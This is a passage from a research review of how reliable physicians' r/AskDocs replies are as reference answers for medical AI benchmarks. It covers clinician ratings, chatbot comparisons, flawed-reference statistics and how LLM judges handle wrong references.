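Few studies compare lay readers' choices with experts' assessments of the same health answers. *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites* (Chu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) comes closest. Registered nurses and library professionals judged 238 answers from Yahoo! Answers, about half in English and half in Chinese, on eight criteria including accuracy, completeness and readability. They considered 46% of the answers poor. The answers users had selected as best matched the professionals' choice 60% of the time.

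How much better than chance the users did depends on how many answers each question had. A random choice would match the professionals' choice half the time with two answers and a fifth of the time with five. Either way, the users and professionals disagreed on 40% of the questions. Chu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because answers mix medical information with social support, and the two are not always compatible.

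A "best answer" is also not quite the same as a high vote score. Burghardt and colleagues found that Stack Exchange users who asked questions relied even more on position and word share when choosing an answer to accept than voters did. They suggest votes may be the better standard of quality. But Stack Exchange voters had to earn 15 reputation points before voting, usually by posting something that others liked, and Reddit voters don't need such a record.

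*Health answer quality evaluation by librarians, nurses, and users in social Q&A* (Oh and Worrall, 2013) reports that users gave the 400 Yahoo! answers higher numerical ratings than librarians and nurses did on almost every criterion. The exceptions were politeness and empathy, on which the three groups did not differ significantly, according to *Quality of Health Answers in Social Q&A*, Oh's poster on the same project. The experts and laypeople therefore disagreed mainly about the content of the answers rather than their tone.

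This is weaker evidence against votes than it looks, because a generous rater can still rank answers correctly, and votes only need to get the ranking right. The researchers also used only answers already marked as best, so they had no losing answers to compare them with.

Votes favoured the less secure answers in a study of computer security. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined Stack Overflow answers that showed programmers how to write security-related code. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, while the secure ones averaged 5. Insecure answers also had about twice as many views, which explains some of the gap, but their scores were nearly three times as high. Even among trusted users with administrative privileges, 34% of answers were insecure.

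Medical questions resemble questions about code security more than questions about English. Insecure code usually runs well, so a programmer who tries it has good reason to upvote it, and the flaw only matters when someone attacks the program. Likewise, a patient with a clot who is told his calf is just strained may feel relieved and upvote the reply before learning that it is wrong. The evidence from code has limits, because the scores are averages that a few very popular answers could have raised, and old answers may have collected votes before anyone considered them insecure. Medical replies can also go out of date and keep their upvotes.

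None of these studies tests votes on replies by verified physicians, the comparison MedRedQA's rule depends on. The Yahoo! answers came from the general public, and some were bad enough to shock the nurses. Two physicians' replies probably differ in subtler ways, so lay voters should find it harder to choose between them. Health professionals may make up a larger share of voters on r/AskDocs, which would help, but how much is unknown.

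Researchers could test this with a fairly small study in which a panel of clinicians judged pairs of physicians' replies to the same post without seeing the votes. If the higher-scoring reply were the more accurate one 60% of the time, about 200 pairs in which the panel preferred one reply would give an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a coin toss. If MedRedQA's questions drew a second physician's reply as often as those in Ayers and colleagues' sample, around 3,400 of them would have one, though researchers would have to retrieve it from Reddit. The panel could also test the threshold by comparing replies that never scored above 1 with replies that did.

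## How do the physicians' replies fare when other clinicians judge them?

Clinicians can check medical claims that most r/AskDocs voters can't. Several research teams have asked clinicians to rate physicians' replies to online questions, usually to compare them with a chatbot's. Those ratings also help show whether the replies are good enough to be reference answers.

### The 2023 ratings

In December 2022, Ayers and colleagues entered each of their 195 r/AskDocs questions into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They removed phrases like "I'm an artificial intelligence" that would reveal who wrote a response. Bringing together a team of five clinicians in fields such as pediatrics, internal medicine and oncology, they had three of them compare the physician's and ChatGPT's responses to each question. The clinicians chose the better response, then rated both from 1 to 5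 for "the quality of information provided" and for empathy. On the quality scale, 1 meant very poor, 3 acceptable and 5 very good.

The clinicians preferred the chatbot's response in 78.6% of their 585 evaluations. The other results are averages of the three ratings for each response.

| | Physicians | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
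| Below acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean empathy | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Mean length in words | 52 | 211 |

GPT-3.5's win over the physicians matters little now that the model is obsolete, but the ratings of the physicians' replies are still relevant because MedRedQA and similar datasets draw on the same forum. If MedRedQA's replies are about as good as the ones rated here, roughly 1,400 of its 5,100 test questions have a reference answer that clinicians would rate below acceptable. The number may be a bit lower, since MedRedQA's vote threshold could have removed some of the worst replies.

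The 27.2% also depends on the cutoff. A reply that two clinicians found acceptable and one found poor averages 2.67, which counts as below acceptable. The same cutoff applied to the chatbot, but the physicians' replies scored much closer to it on average, so one strict rater could put many more physician replies than chatbot replies below it.

Ayers and colleagues explain that researchers average ratings in this way "when there is no ground truth in the outcome being studied", as in judging figure skating. This is a sensible way to find out which response clinicians prefer, but it can't establish that a reply is correct.

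### Quality of information and accuracy

The clinicians never rated accuracy separately. Ayers and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that accuracy was only one component of the quality rating. A correct reply could therefore get a low rating for being too short, unclear or abrupt, and a wrong one could get a high rating if nobody noticed the mistake. The share of replies with a factual error could be well below 27.2% or above it. Robert Shmerling's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* (2024) likewise notes that the study wasn't designed to prove that the chatbot's answers were accurate.

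In one exchange, someone who had run into a metal bar asked whether they needed to see a doctor for a lump on their head, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs, such as vomiting, confusion and limb weakness, and told them to rush to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list within a much longer answer about concussion, caution and rest.

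The physician's reply scored higher than the chatbot's on quality (4.67 to 4.33) but much lower on empathy (2.33 to 4.67). All three clinicians preferred the chatbot's response, though at least one would presumably have chosen the physician's if they had cared only about the information. The physician's list would work well as a reference answer because a grader can check each item, but even this reply left out seizures and clear fluid from the nose or ears, which the chatbot mentioned.

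The opposite happened with a question about a cough that had lasted three to four weeks. The chatbot scored slightly higher on both quality and empathy, yet two of the three clinicians preferred the physician's reply. The physician had suggested that a cough that worsens at night might be mild asthma and that an inhaler might help, while the chatbot mostly gave general advice about fluids, humidifiers and seeing a doctor. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, called the question "Which response is better?" rather vague.

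In the same collection, James Davenport, a professor of information technology, points to a case where all three clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply although the physician's was more accurate. Someone had swallowed a toothpick. The physician said it had probably reached the intestines and told them to go to an emergency room if their stomach started to hurt. The chatbot also told them to seek care for symptoms, but said that without any, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through. The clinicians gave the chatbot's reply 4.67 for quality and the physician's 3.33. Davenport is not a clinician, but his objection to the chatbot's assurance is sound, because a toothpick can lodge in the gut before it causes any pain.

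Tone may have affected the quality ratings too. Among the physicians' replies, quality and empathy ratings had a correlation of 0.59. The ratings don't show whether kinder physicians are also more thorough or whether a kind reply just seems better informed.

An acceptable reply can leave out things that a reference answer needs, as the invented reply about lisinopril did. A person who had splashed bleach in their eye asked whether they might go blind. The physician said they would probably be fine, told them to flush the eye whenever a chemical gets into it, and gave the number for Poison Control. The reply scored 3.33, although it doesn't say how long to rinse the eye or which symptoms need urgent care.

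### Does length explain the chatbot's lead?

A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer. Mirella Lapata, another professor of natural language processing, told the Science Media Centre that without controlling for length, nobody could know whether the clinicians had judged style or content.

Ayers and colleagues checked whether physicians' longer replies fared better. Clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply 71.4% of the time when the physician's reply was above the median length, and 62.0% of the time when it was among the longest quarter. Davenport concluded that the chatbot might not win a comparison at equal length. That is possible, but physicians who wrote more may also have thought harder about the question, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of length.

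In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) tried to compare physicians' and chatbots' replies of equal length. They took 200 cancer questions that verified physicians had answered on r/AskDocs between 2018 and May 2023. The physicians' replies averaged 125 words, and the researchers told three chatbots to keep to that length. GPT-3.5 averaged 136 words, GPT-4 140 and Claude 198. Three specialists in cancer or palliative care, from a group of six, then rated each response without knowing its author.

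The physicians averaged 3.00 for overall quality, compared with 3.25 for GPT-3.5, 3.52 for GPT-4 and 3.56 for Claude. GPT-3.5 led the physicians by only 0.25 points, compared with 0.87 in the earlier study. Reply length probably explains much of the difference, although the questions and raters also changed. The physicians' score matters more than the gap for deciding whether their replies can serve as reference answers, and it was no better than in the earlier study even though their replies were more than twice as long.

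Short replies can also score much higher than AI replies if experts prepare them carefully. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used the same quality scale to rate answers to 70 questions that hospital staff, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to a drug information centre at Hannover Medical School. Physicians and pharmacists at the centre draft each answer, and a senior physician must approve it. An answer typically takes 30 to 120 minutes. The centre's answers had a median length of 77 words, and GPT-3.5's had 186. All three raters gave the centre a median of 5 for quality and GPT-3.5 a median of 2, and preferred the centre's answer at least 97% of the time.

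The comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-3.5, because the questions were in German, were harder than most on r/AskDocs, and included unexplained medical abbreviations. But the result shows that clinicians don't automatically mark down short answers. A volunteer's 17-word reply is also very different from a specialist team's 77-word reply, even though both count as a physician's answer.

### Could the raters tell who wrote what?

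Davenport also suspected that the clinicians in the 2023 study could tell from length and style whether a physician or the chatbot had written each answer. Ayers and colleagues don't report asking their raters to guess. Krichevsky and colleagues removed the same kind of giveaway phrases and did ask, and their raters identified between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's answers. In both studies, the raters were also co-authors, which both teams acknowledge could have biased the ratings.

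Knowing who wrote a response could raise or lower its ratings. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, measured this effect in lay readers. They took 65 of the 195 exchanges and asked each of 1,454 online participants to imagine being the patient and rate one response. The study varied both who wrote the response and who participants were told had written it, so a participant might read a physician's reply labeled as a chatbot's, or the reverse.

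| True author | Stated author | Quality | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Physician | 3.22 | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 3.10 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| Chatbot | Physician | 4.19 | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.94 | 3.30 | 3.58 |

Participants gave higher ratings when they thought a physician had written the response, whoever the true author was. The physician label raised quality ratings by 0.12 to 0.25 points and trust ratings by 0.36 points. The text itself mattered much more. With the label held constant, the chatbot's responses scored 0.84 to 0.97 points higher on quality than the physicians'.

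The effect of the label is a little less certain than the effect of the text. Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't correctly say which author they had been told about, and about two thirds of the remaining participants were in the groups told "physician". If the groups started out equal, the exclusions removed many more people from the groups told "chatbot", and those who remained may have been unusual.

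If the clinicians in the 2023 study guessed who wrote each reply and reacted as these participants did, their ratings of the physicians' replies would be too generous, if anything. But the clinicians were working on a paper about AI assistants and may have reacted quite differently from members of the public.

Ruben and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the replies were correct, and the participants could hardly have judged that. The ratings from 11 trained research assistants, who coded the texts without knowing that AI had written any of them, are more useful for assessing reference answers. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians' replies scored 1.51 for biomedical information, compared with 2.07 for the chatbot's, and 1.61 for encouraging follow-up, compared with 2.71. The biggest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with the physicians' scoring 2.42 and the chatbot's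 1.11.

The researchers also left out the 12 replies, of the original 195, that asked the patient for more information. Asking is often the best thing a physician can do, but a reply that only asks how long a fever has lasted doesn't work as a reference answer, because it contains no advice to compare with a model's.

### Empathy and readability on other sites

A reference answer doesn't need to be kind, so the empathy results matter mainly because kindness can influence how raters score an answer's other qualities, and because r/AskDocs may be unusually blunt. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal that published the 2023 study, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) argue that the physicians were writing in the style of a social network while the chatbot used its standard chat manner. They suggest the results might have been more comparable if the researchers had told the chatbot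 to answer like a Reddit user. The journal also published a reply by Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023).

The chatbots' advantage in empathy extends beyond Reddit, though not everywhere. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four. AI responses scored about one standard deviation higher than physicians' (1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). The four studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, and none of the ten studies was a randomised trial. The review's methods section includes the 2023 study among the four, but its results section doesn't.

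The individual studies help explain the wide interval, and they show that physicians' online answers are not always worse than a chatbot's. In one on inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT and the specialists scored almost the same for empathy (3.98 and 3.95). In another, patients with multiple sclerosis gave ChatGPT a lead of only 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Evaluators of Chinese answers about autism rated ChatGPT as more empathetic but found the physicians' answers more useful and preferred them overall, 46.9% to 34.9%.

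Physicians also write longer answers on a paid site. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, studied 100 answers from iCliniq, where patients can pay to ask verified physicians a question. The physicians' answers averaged 193.5 words, nearly four times the physician average in the 2023 study. GPT-4o's answers averaged 476.5 words, and those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 889.1.

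Two of the researchers labeled each sentence as neutral or as one of six emotions. Neutral sentences were the most common kind in all 100 of the physicians' answers and in 99 of the 100 from each chatbot. The chatbots' answers were therefore also mostly plain information, but they expressed a wider range of emotions.

The physicians' answers were easier to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their US grade level was 9.2, compared with 9.9 for GPT-4o's and 11.3 for Gemini's. But in the cancer study, the specialists rated the physicians' replies as less readable than GPT-4's, even though the physicians' had a lower grade level. Chen, Parsa and colleagues suggest this was partly due to informal language and uneven grammar and spelling, neither of which would make a reply less accurate.

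### When clinicians rate correctness

Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) measured correctness directly in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*. They collected 100 questions, 20 from each of five fields, from a German website where a panel of specialists answers patients, and had GPT-4 answer them too. Three physicians from the relevant field rated every answer from 1 (totally incorrect) to 5 (totally correct). The panel's answers averaged 3.55, roughly halfway between "partially correct" and "mostly correct", and GPT-4's averaged 4.51. The raters also found potentially harmful advice more often in the panel's answers.

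That is a disappointing score for specialists answering questions in their own field, and r/AskDocs doesn't guarantee that a specialist in the relevant field will answer. An earlier study of an ophthalmology site, which Armbruster and colleagues summarise, had a more favourable result. Independent ophthalmologists compared 200 answers by other ophthalmologists with ChatGPT's and found incorrect or inappropriate content about equally often in both.

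Even a rating of correctness can partly measure completeness. In the Hannover study, the raters' comments showed that they counted some omissions as factual errors. The three most serious errors that a separate reviewer found in the centre's answers were all omissions, such as not mentioning that two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding. By contrast, one of the chatbot's worst errors was describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. If the German raters also marked answers down for what they left out, the panel's 3.55 may reflect brief answers more than false ones.

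The number of errors found also depends on the rater. Krichevsky and colleagues chose raters with 1, 4 and 23 years of professional experience. The least experienced found factual errors in 4 of the centre's 70 answers, and the most experienced found them in 12. Across all the answers, the raters agreed poorly about errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better, with an alpha of 0.943.

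Some mistakes take specialist knowledge to spot. Armbruster and colleagues give the example that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer. At least one of three physicians flagged 16 of GPT-4's 100 answers as potentially harmful, but two physicians agreed on only one of those answers. Patients rated the flagged answers as highly as the rest, which is another reason not to expect lay votes to catch such errors.

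The cancer study comes closest to testing whether r/AskDocs replies are correct, because its specialists rated medical accuracy separately from completeness and focus. The physicians averaged 3.16 for accuracy, just above acceptable. GPT-3.5 scored 3.31, which was not significantly different, while GPT-4 scored 3.57 and Claude 3.55. The physicians came closest to all three chatbots on accuracy and fell furthest behind on completeness, where they averaged 2.89. This is consistent with their replies being incomplete more often than inaccurate.

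The study is a limited check on reference answers. The replies were all about cancer, and the researchers didn't match the raters to questions in their own subspecialty. The average accuracy score also can't be converted into an error rate. Its narrow confidence interval, from 3.08 to 3.23, suggests that about two thirds of the replies scored between 2.6 and 3.7, so most were neither excellent nor terrible. But a reply could score 3 because it was vague, because it was right about the main point and wrong about a detail, or because one specialist rated it good and another poor.

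No published study seems to have had clinicians mark a sample of r/AskDocs replies as right or wrong, so nobody knows what share of the reference answers in MedRedQA contain a medical error.

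## What does a flawed reference answer do to a model's score?

Even without a known error rate, anyone can work out what a given number of wrong reference answers would do to a model's score.

### The formula

Suppose each question has one correct answer, and the judge accepts a response only when it matches the reference answer. Then:

score = r × s1 + (1 − r) × s2

Here r is the share of reference answers that are correct, s1 is how often the model agrees with a correct reference, and s2 is how often it repeats the error in a wrong one. The model's accuracy on questions with a correct reference is also s1.

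A perfect model always agrees with a correct reference and never repeats a reference's error, so s1 is 1, s2 is 0, and the score is r. If 80% of the references are correct, the perfect model scores 80%. A model can beat that only by making some of the same mistakes as the references.

A model's score can differ from its true accuracy only on questions with a wrong reference, so the gap is at most 1 − r in either direction. If a model scores 60% when r is 0.8, its true accuracy could be as high as 80%, provided it correctly answered every question with a wrong reference and was marked wrong each time. Its true accuracy could be as low as 40% if it earned 20 of its 60 points by repeating the references' errors.

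As models improve, wrong references account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 questions have a wrong reference, and a model is right 90% of the time and never repeats a reference's error. It is marked wrong on 95 of the 950 questions with a correct reference and on all 50 of the others. On 45 of those 145 apparent mistakes (31%), the model was right. A better model that is right 98% of the time would have 69 apparent mistakes and be right on 49 of them (71%). Someone reading those 69 answers to learn where the model goes wrong would mostly be reading correct answers.

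### How the worse model can win

A low ceiling would do little harm if it lowered every model's score equally, but it lowers scores unequally if some models repeat the references' errors more than others. Suppose r is 0.8 and two models are equally good on the questions with correct references.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the reference is right | 95% | 95% |
| Right when the reference is wrong | 95% | 45% |
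| Repeats the error when the reference is wrong | 1% | 50% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Score | 76.2% | 86.0% |

Model A scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.762, and model B scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. Model B scores almost ten points higher even though it is wrong three times as often.

These numbers are invented, and 50% is a high rate of repeating errors. But because the models tie on the good questions, model B would score higher even if it repeated only 2% of the errors. To cancel out model B's advantage, model A would need to be 12.25 points more accurate on the good questions, or 2.6 points if r were 0.95. Wrong references are therefore most likely to reverse the order of models with similar accuracy.

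Contamination is the most obvious reason a model would repeat a reference's error. r/AskDocs is public, and a model that has memorised a reply will repeat it, right or wrong. A model can also make the same mistake without having seen the reply, because it learned from the same sources as the physician. For example, it could have picked up the 2014 advice on aspirin from years of web pages that agreed with it.

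Other errors are hard to repeat. If a physician misread the post, or was looking at a photo that the dataset lacks, no model is likely to give the same wrong answer. Those errors lower all models' scores by about the same amount, so they don't change the ranking. Two general-purpose models trained on much the same web text probably differ by far less than 49 points in how often they repeat errors. The difference could be larger if only one model had been trained on the forum's replies, as Nguyen and colleagues' models were.

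### The same problem in diagnostic testing

Medical researchers have dealt with flawed reference standards for decades, because they usually evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an older, imperfect one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls the resulting error "imperfect gold standard bias" and explains that it can make the new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tests tend to err on the same patients.

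*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example that shows both effects. If the example is scaled to 1,000 people, 200 have typhoid. The older test detects only 100 of them but gives no false positives, while the new test detects 160.

If the tests miss patients independently, the new test finds 80 of the older test's 100 cases, so its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, is correctly measured as 80%. But it also finds 80 patients whom the older test missed, and these count as false alarms. They lower its measured specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, from 90% to 82%.

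If the two tests tend to miss the same patients (with a correlation of 0.4), the new test finds 96 of the older test's 100 cases, so its measured sensitivity rises to 96%. It still detects only 160 of the 200 sick people.

The bias also occurs with real tests. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* examined tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, on 623 patient samples. The usual standard is to grow the bacteria in a laboratory. This misses some infections, so comparing the newer tests with it made them all look worse than they were.

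In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) studied the situation closest to that of models A and B, where two tests are compared using an imperfect standard. They warn that such a standard can bias the comparison between the tests as well as the estimate of each test's accuracy.

Some statistical methods can correct for a flawed standard. Those in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* require the standard's accuracy to be known and assume that the new test's errors are independent of the standard's. The accuracy of r/AskDocs replies is unknown, and contamination would violate the independence assumption.

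Forum answers have one advantage over diagnostic tests as a reference. A diagnostic test usually has two possible results, so if an older test and a new one are both wrong about a patient, they must agree. A written answer can be wrong in many ways, and two wrong answers seldom match by accident. So s2 should be low unless the model and the physician share a misconception or the model has seen the physician's reply.

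### What the judge does with a wrong reference

The formula assumes that the judge follows the reference even when the reference is wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 13 judge models and four sets of general questions. They replaced correct references with wrong ones and checked whether each judge still marked responses by their agreement with the reference.

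GPT-4o often didn't follow reference answers that were wrong. On a set of science questions, it followed the original references 98.5% of the time, but only 49.8% of the time when the reference was a random wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. With plausible wrong references, the rate fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 followed even the random references 95.3% of the time.

The judges' most common failure was to reject a response that matched the wrong reference. In a medical test, this would help, because a model would gain less from repeating a physician's error. But physicians' errors are presumably plausible, so GPT-4o would probably follow most of them when judging, and GPT-5 nearly all. Lee and colleagues also found that judges almost always followed a wrong reference when it matched their own belief. A judge is therefore least likely to correct outdated advice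 that it learned too, which is also the kind of error a tested model is most likely to repeat.

LLM judges can also rely too much on a reference answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), LLMs that were given a deliberately false solution marked some students' correct physics answers close to zero. They still ranked the answers fairly well. The correlation between Gemini's ranking and the human markers' was 0.845 without a solution and 0.744 with the false one. However, the false solution was the same for every student, and students who had never seen it had no special reason to repeat its mistakes.

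### Incomplete references

A reply can be accurate but leave out something important. Judging by the specialists' ratings of cancer replies, such omissions are probably more common on r/AskDocs than false statements. They break the assumption that s1 measures accuracy. Even if every reference were correct, a model could get full marks for a poor response, or lose marks for a good one if the judge objects to correct information that the physician didn't mention.

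Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often incomplete references lead to unfair marks on trivia questions. Annotators fact-checked 400 answers that had already been labelled using reference lists. About 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. In an earlier set of 624 answers, an LLM judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference list was incomplete. Trivia answers are only a few words long, but a reply to a patient contains several pieces of advice, so a reference can leave out much more.

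A reference helps a judge most when the question has a single answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave LLM judges different kinds of evidence for detecting errors. On 500 pairs with a known answer, the reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items) from 0.645 to 0.919. On FRANK, a set of machine-written news summaries, the reference was one acceptable summary among many. A judge that saw it instead of the article marked correct sentences as wrong and scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge with no evidence. A medical question like "What class of drug is lisinopril?" resembles the 500 pairs, but "Should I worry about this cough?" is much more like a news summary because it has many acceptable answers.

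Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the judge's instructions. *HealMed* tells its judge not to penalise correct and relevant information just because the reference lacks it. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), which asks questions about hospital discharge summaries, describes the reference as a hint and requires only the details that the question asks for.

Munnangi and Savage give GPT-4o some similar latitude. A response can get full marks without using the physician's wording or covering every detail, and their list of faults doesn't include correct extra content. But if the physician included important information that the patient hadn't asked for, the model must include it too.

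The rule that urgency must match the physician's can also lead a judge to penalize a response for extra content. Suppose a model tells the woman with the lisinopril cough to see her doctor on Monday, as the physician did, and adds that she should call an ambulance if her lips or tongue swell. This is better advice than the physician's. But a judge who overlooks that the ambulance is only for swelling, and that the advice for the cough is the same, would mark the response as too alarming.

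### Five models on ThReadMed-QA

ThReadMed-QA is the clearest case of a low score that could come from the models, the references or the judge. Munnangi and Savage tested five models on 238 conversations containing 948 questions, with a balance of short, medium and long conversations. The models answered each patient's questions in order and could see their own earlier answers. GPT-4o compared every response with the physician's reply and gave it 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The means below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

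| | Mean score | Fully correct | Partially correct | Incorrect | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 41.2% | 47.5% | 11.3% | 386 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 28.1% | 52.7% | 19.2% | 227 |
| GPT-4o | 53.4 | 18.6% | 69.7% | 11.7% | 264 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7 | 12.9% | 65.6% | 21.5% | 330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.2 | 6.2% | 72.0% | 21.7% | 323 |

No model got full marks on 449 of the 948 questions (47.4%). Munnangi and Savage conclude that a "structural gap" separates these models from a physician's consultation.

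The models surely made mistakes, and the test clearly measures something, since GPT-5 comes first and the weakest model last. But "fully correct" is a demanding standard. GPT-5 lost about two thirds of its points on responses that got half marks, and the judge is not allowed to give half marks to a response with incorrect medical information. By the judge's verdicts, then, 88.7% of GPT-5's responses had no factual errors. The half-mark responses usually lacked something the physician had included, or the physician's degree of caution.

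Munnangi and Savage also write in their discussion that GPT-5 scored 41% "on the first turn" of a consultation, but that figure is for all turns. GPT-5's mean on patients' first questions was 75.2, which is possible only if at least half of those responses were fully correct.

Response length doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the models' scores, although GPT-5's responses were about six times as long as the physicians' 62-word replies and so gave the judge far more material in which to find a fault. The model with the longest responses scored highest, and within each model, length and score were barely correlated (−0.091 for GPT-4o, and between −0.02 and 0.02 for GPT-5 and Gemini). These results don't show how a model would score if it wrote only 62 words.

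Somewhat surprisingly, a 386-word response often lacks something that a 62-word reply contains. Perhaps GPT-5 gives patients too much general advice and misses the point that matters. Or perhaps the physician's reply includes a choice, such as waiting until Monday, that a second physician wouldn't have made either.

A patient's follow-up question responds to the physician's previous reply, which the model never saw. For example, a patient may ask "how long should I take it?" about a drug that only the physician had mentioned. This could explain why GPT-5's mean score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third.

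Munnangi and Savage tested a similar idea by replacing each model's earlier answers with the physician's actual replies and rerunning 710 follow-up questions. If missing context were the main problem, scores should have gone up, but on the third question they went down for three of the five models.

| Mean score on the third question | With the model's own earlier answers | With the physician's earlier replies |
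|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1 | 35.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6 | 45.6 |

Gemini's increase wasn't statistically significant. Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are harder, and that a model's own earlier answers help it. The result does make it unlikely that missing context explains most of the decline. But a model that sees short replies under its own name may start to write short replies too, and so leave out things the judge checks for. The paper gives no word counts for this version of the test.

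The experiment also can't distinguish hard questions from arbitrary references, because the judge used the same physician's next reply as the reference both times. Some follow-ups aren't questions. For example, a patient writes "that makes sense", and the physician adds a warning. A model that just says "glad to help" fails to match the reference, and Munnangi and Savage regard such failures as a safety problem. That judgment is less fair if this physician happened to think of a warning that other good physicians might have left out.

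Munnangi and Savage call their grading instructions "calibrated", but they list checking their AI judge's scores against physicians' ratings as future work. Such checks have given mixed results elsewhere. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between judges and physicians of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from notes, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety. Physicians agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.57 to 0.73, so some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task.

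The kinds of errors judges make are more worrying here than how many they make. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a judge agreed substantially with six medical experts (a kappa of 0.649, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but it relied more on surface similarity to the reference, while the experts focused on clinically relevant errors. Half marks on ThReadMed-QA mostly depend on what a response leaves out, and *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) calls it an open question whether an LLM can match clinicians at judging completeness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately on each one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that bias can also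 distort comparisons between models when overall agreement looks high. GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the models tested on ThReadMed-QA. It came third, which doesn't suggest that it favoured itself but doesn't rule it out.

Disagreement between experts is enough by itself to make a good diagnostic test look worse, according to *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*. The results table gives the average length of physicians' replies but no score for them. A physician's reply would trivially match itself, so the useful comparison is with a second physician who answers the same questions without seeing the first one's replies. GPT-5's 41.2% would be poor if GPT-4o rated 90% of the second physician's replies fully correct, but about as good as a physician's score if it rated 40% fully correct. Without a second physician, the 47.4% is best read as the share of questions on which GPT-4o judged that no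 model matched one particular physician.

### One set of claims, four different scores

Huang and colleagues come closer to checking what r/AskDocs physicians write against other sources. They broke the rewritten replies in AskDocsAI into about 14 claims each and had language models mark each claim true or false using four methods.

| Checked against | Claims marked true |
|---|---|
| The physician's original reply | 93.35% |
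| The knowledge of OpenBioLLM, a medical model | 95.12% |
| GPT-4o's knowledge | 70.47% |
| Passages from medical literature | 62.96% |

The same text is therefore 63% or 95% factual, depending on the standard. The difference between the two scores means that, on average, at least 23% of the claims were supported by the physician's reply but not by GPT-4o.

Huang and colleagues checked replies rewritten by a model they had told not to change the recommendations, so the 93.35% mostly shows that the model followed that instruction. It doesn't measure how often the physicians were wrong. Some of the claims also can't be true or false in general. For example, "I spoke to your doctor" counts as true when the physician's reply says so, but no textbook can confirm it. In a small sample that two annotators checked by hand, 15% of the claims were of this kind.

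The literature score has another weakness. Software retrieved five passages for each claim, and the verifier often marked a true claim false because none of them covered it. OpenBioLLM made the opposite error and accepted most claims, including badly formed ones.

A comparison with Yahoo! Answers is the best reason for caution. Huang and colleagues ran the same process on answers that members of the public wrote there, which they describe as generally lower in quality. GPT-4o marked 81.66% of the claims in these answers true, compared with 70.47% for AskDocsAI, and the literature supported 61.28%, about the same share as for AskDocsAI. It is much more likely that these percentages depend heavily on how people phrase things than that the public gives more accurate medical advice than verified physicians.

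In these results, measured accuracy changes a great deal with the choice of reference. Huang and colleagues advise against relying on a single score. They didn't have clinicians decide which was right when GPT-4o and the physician's reply disagreed.

### Two audits of other medical references

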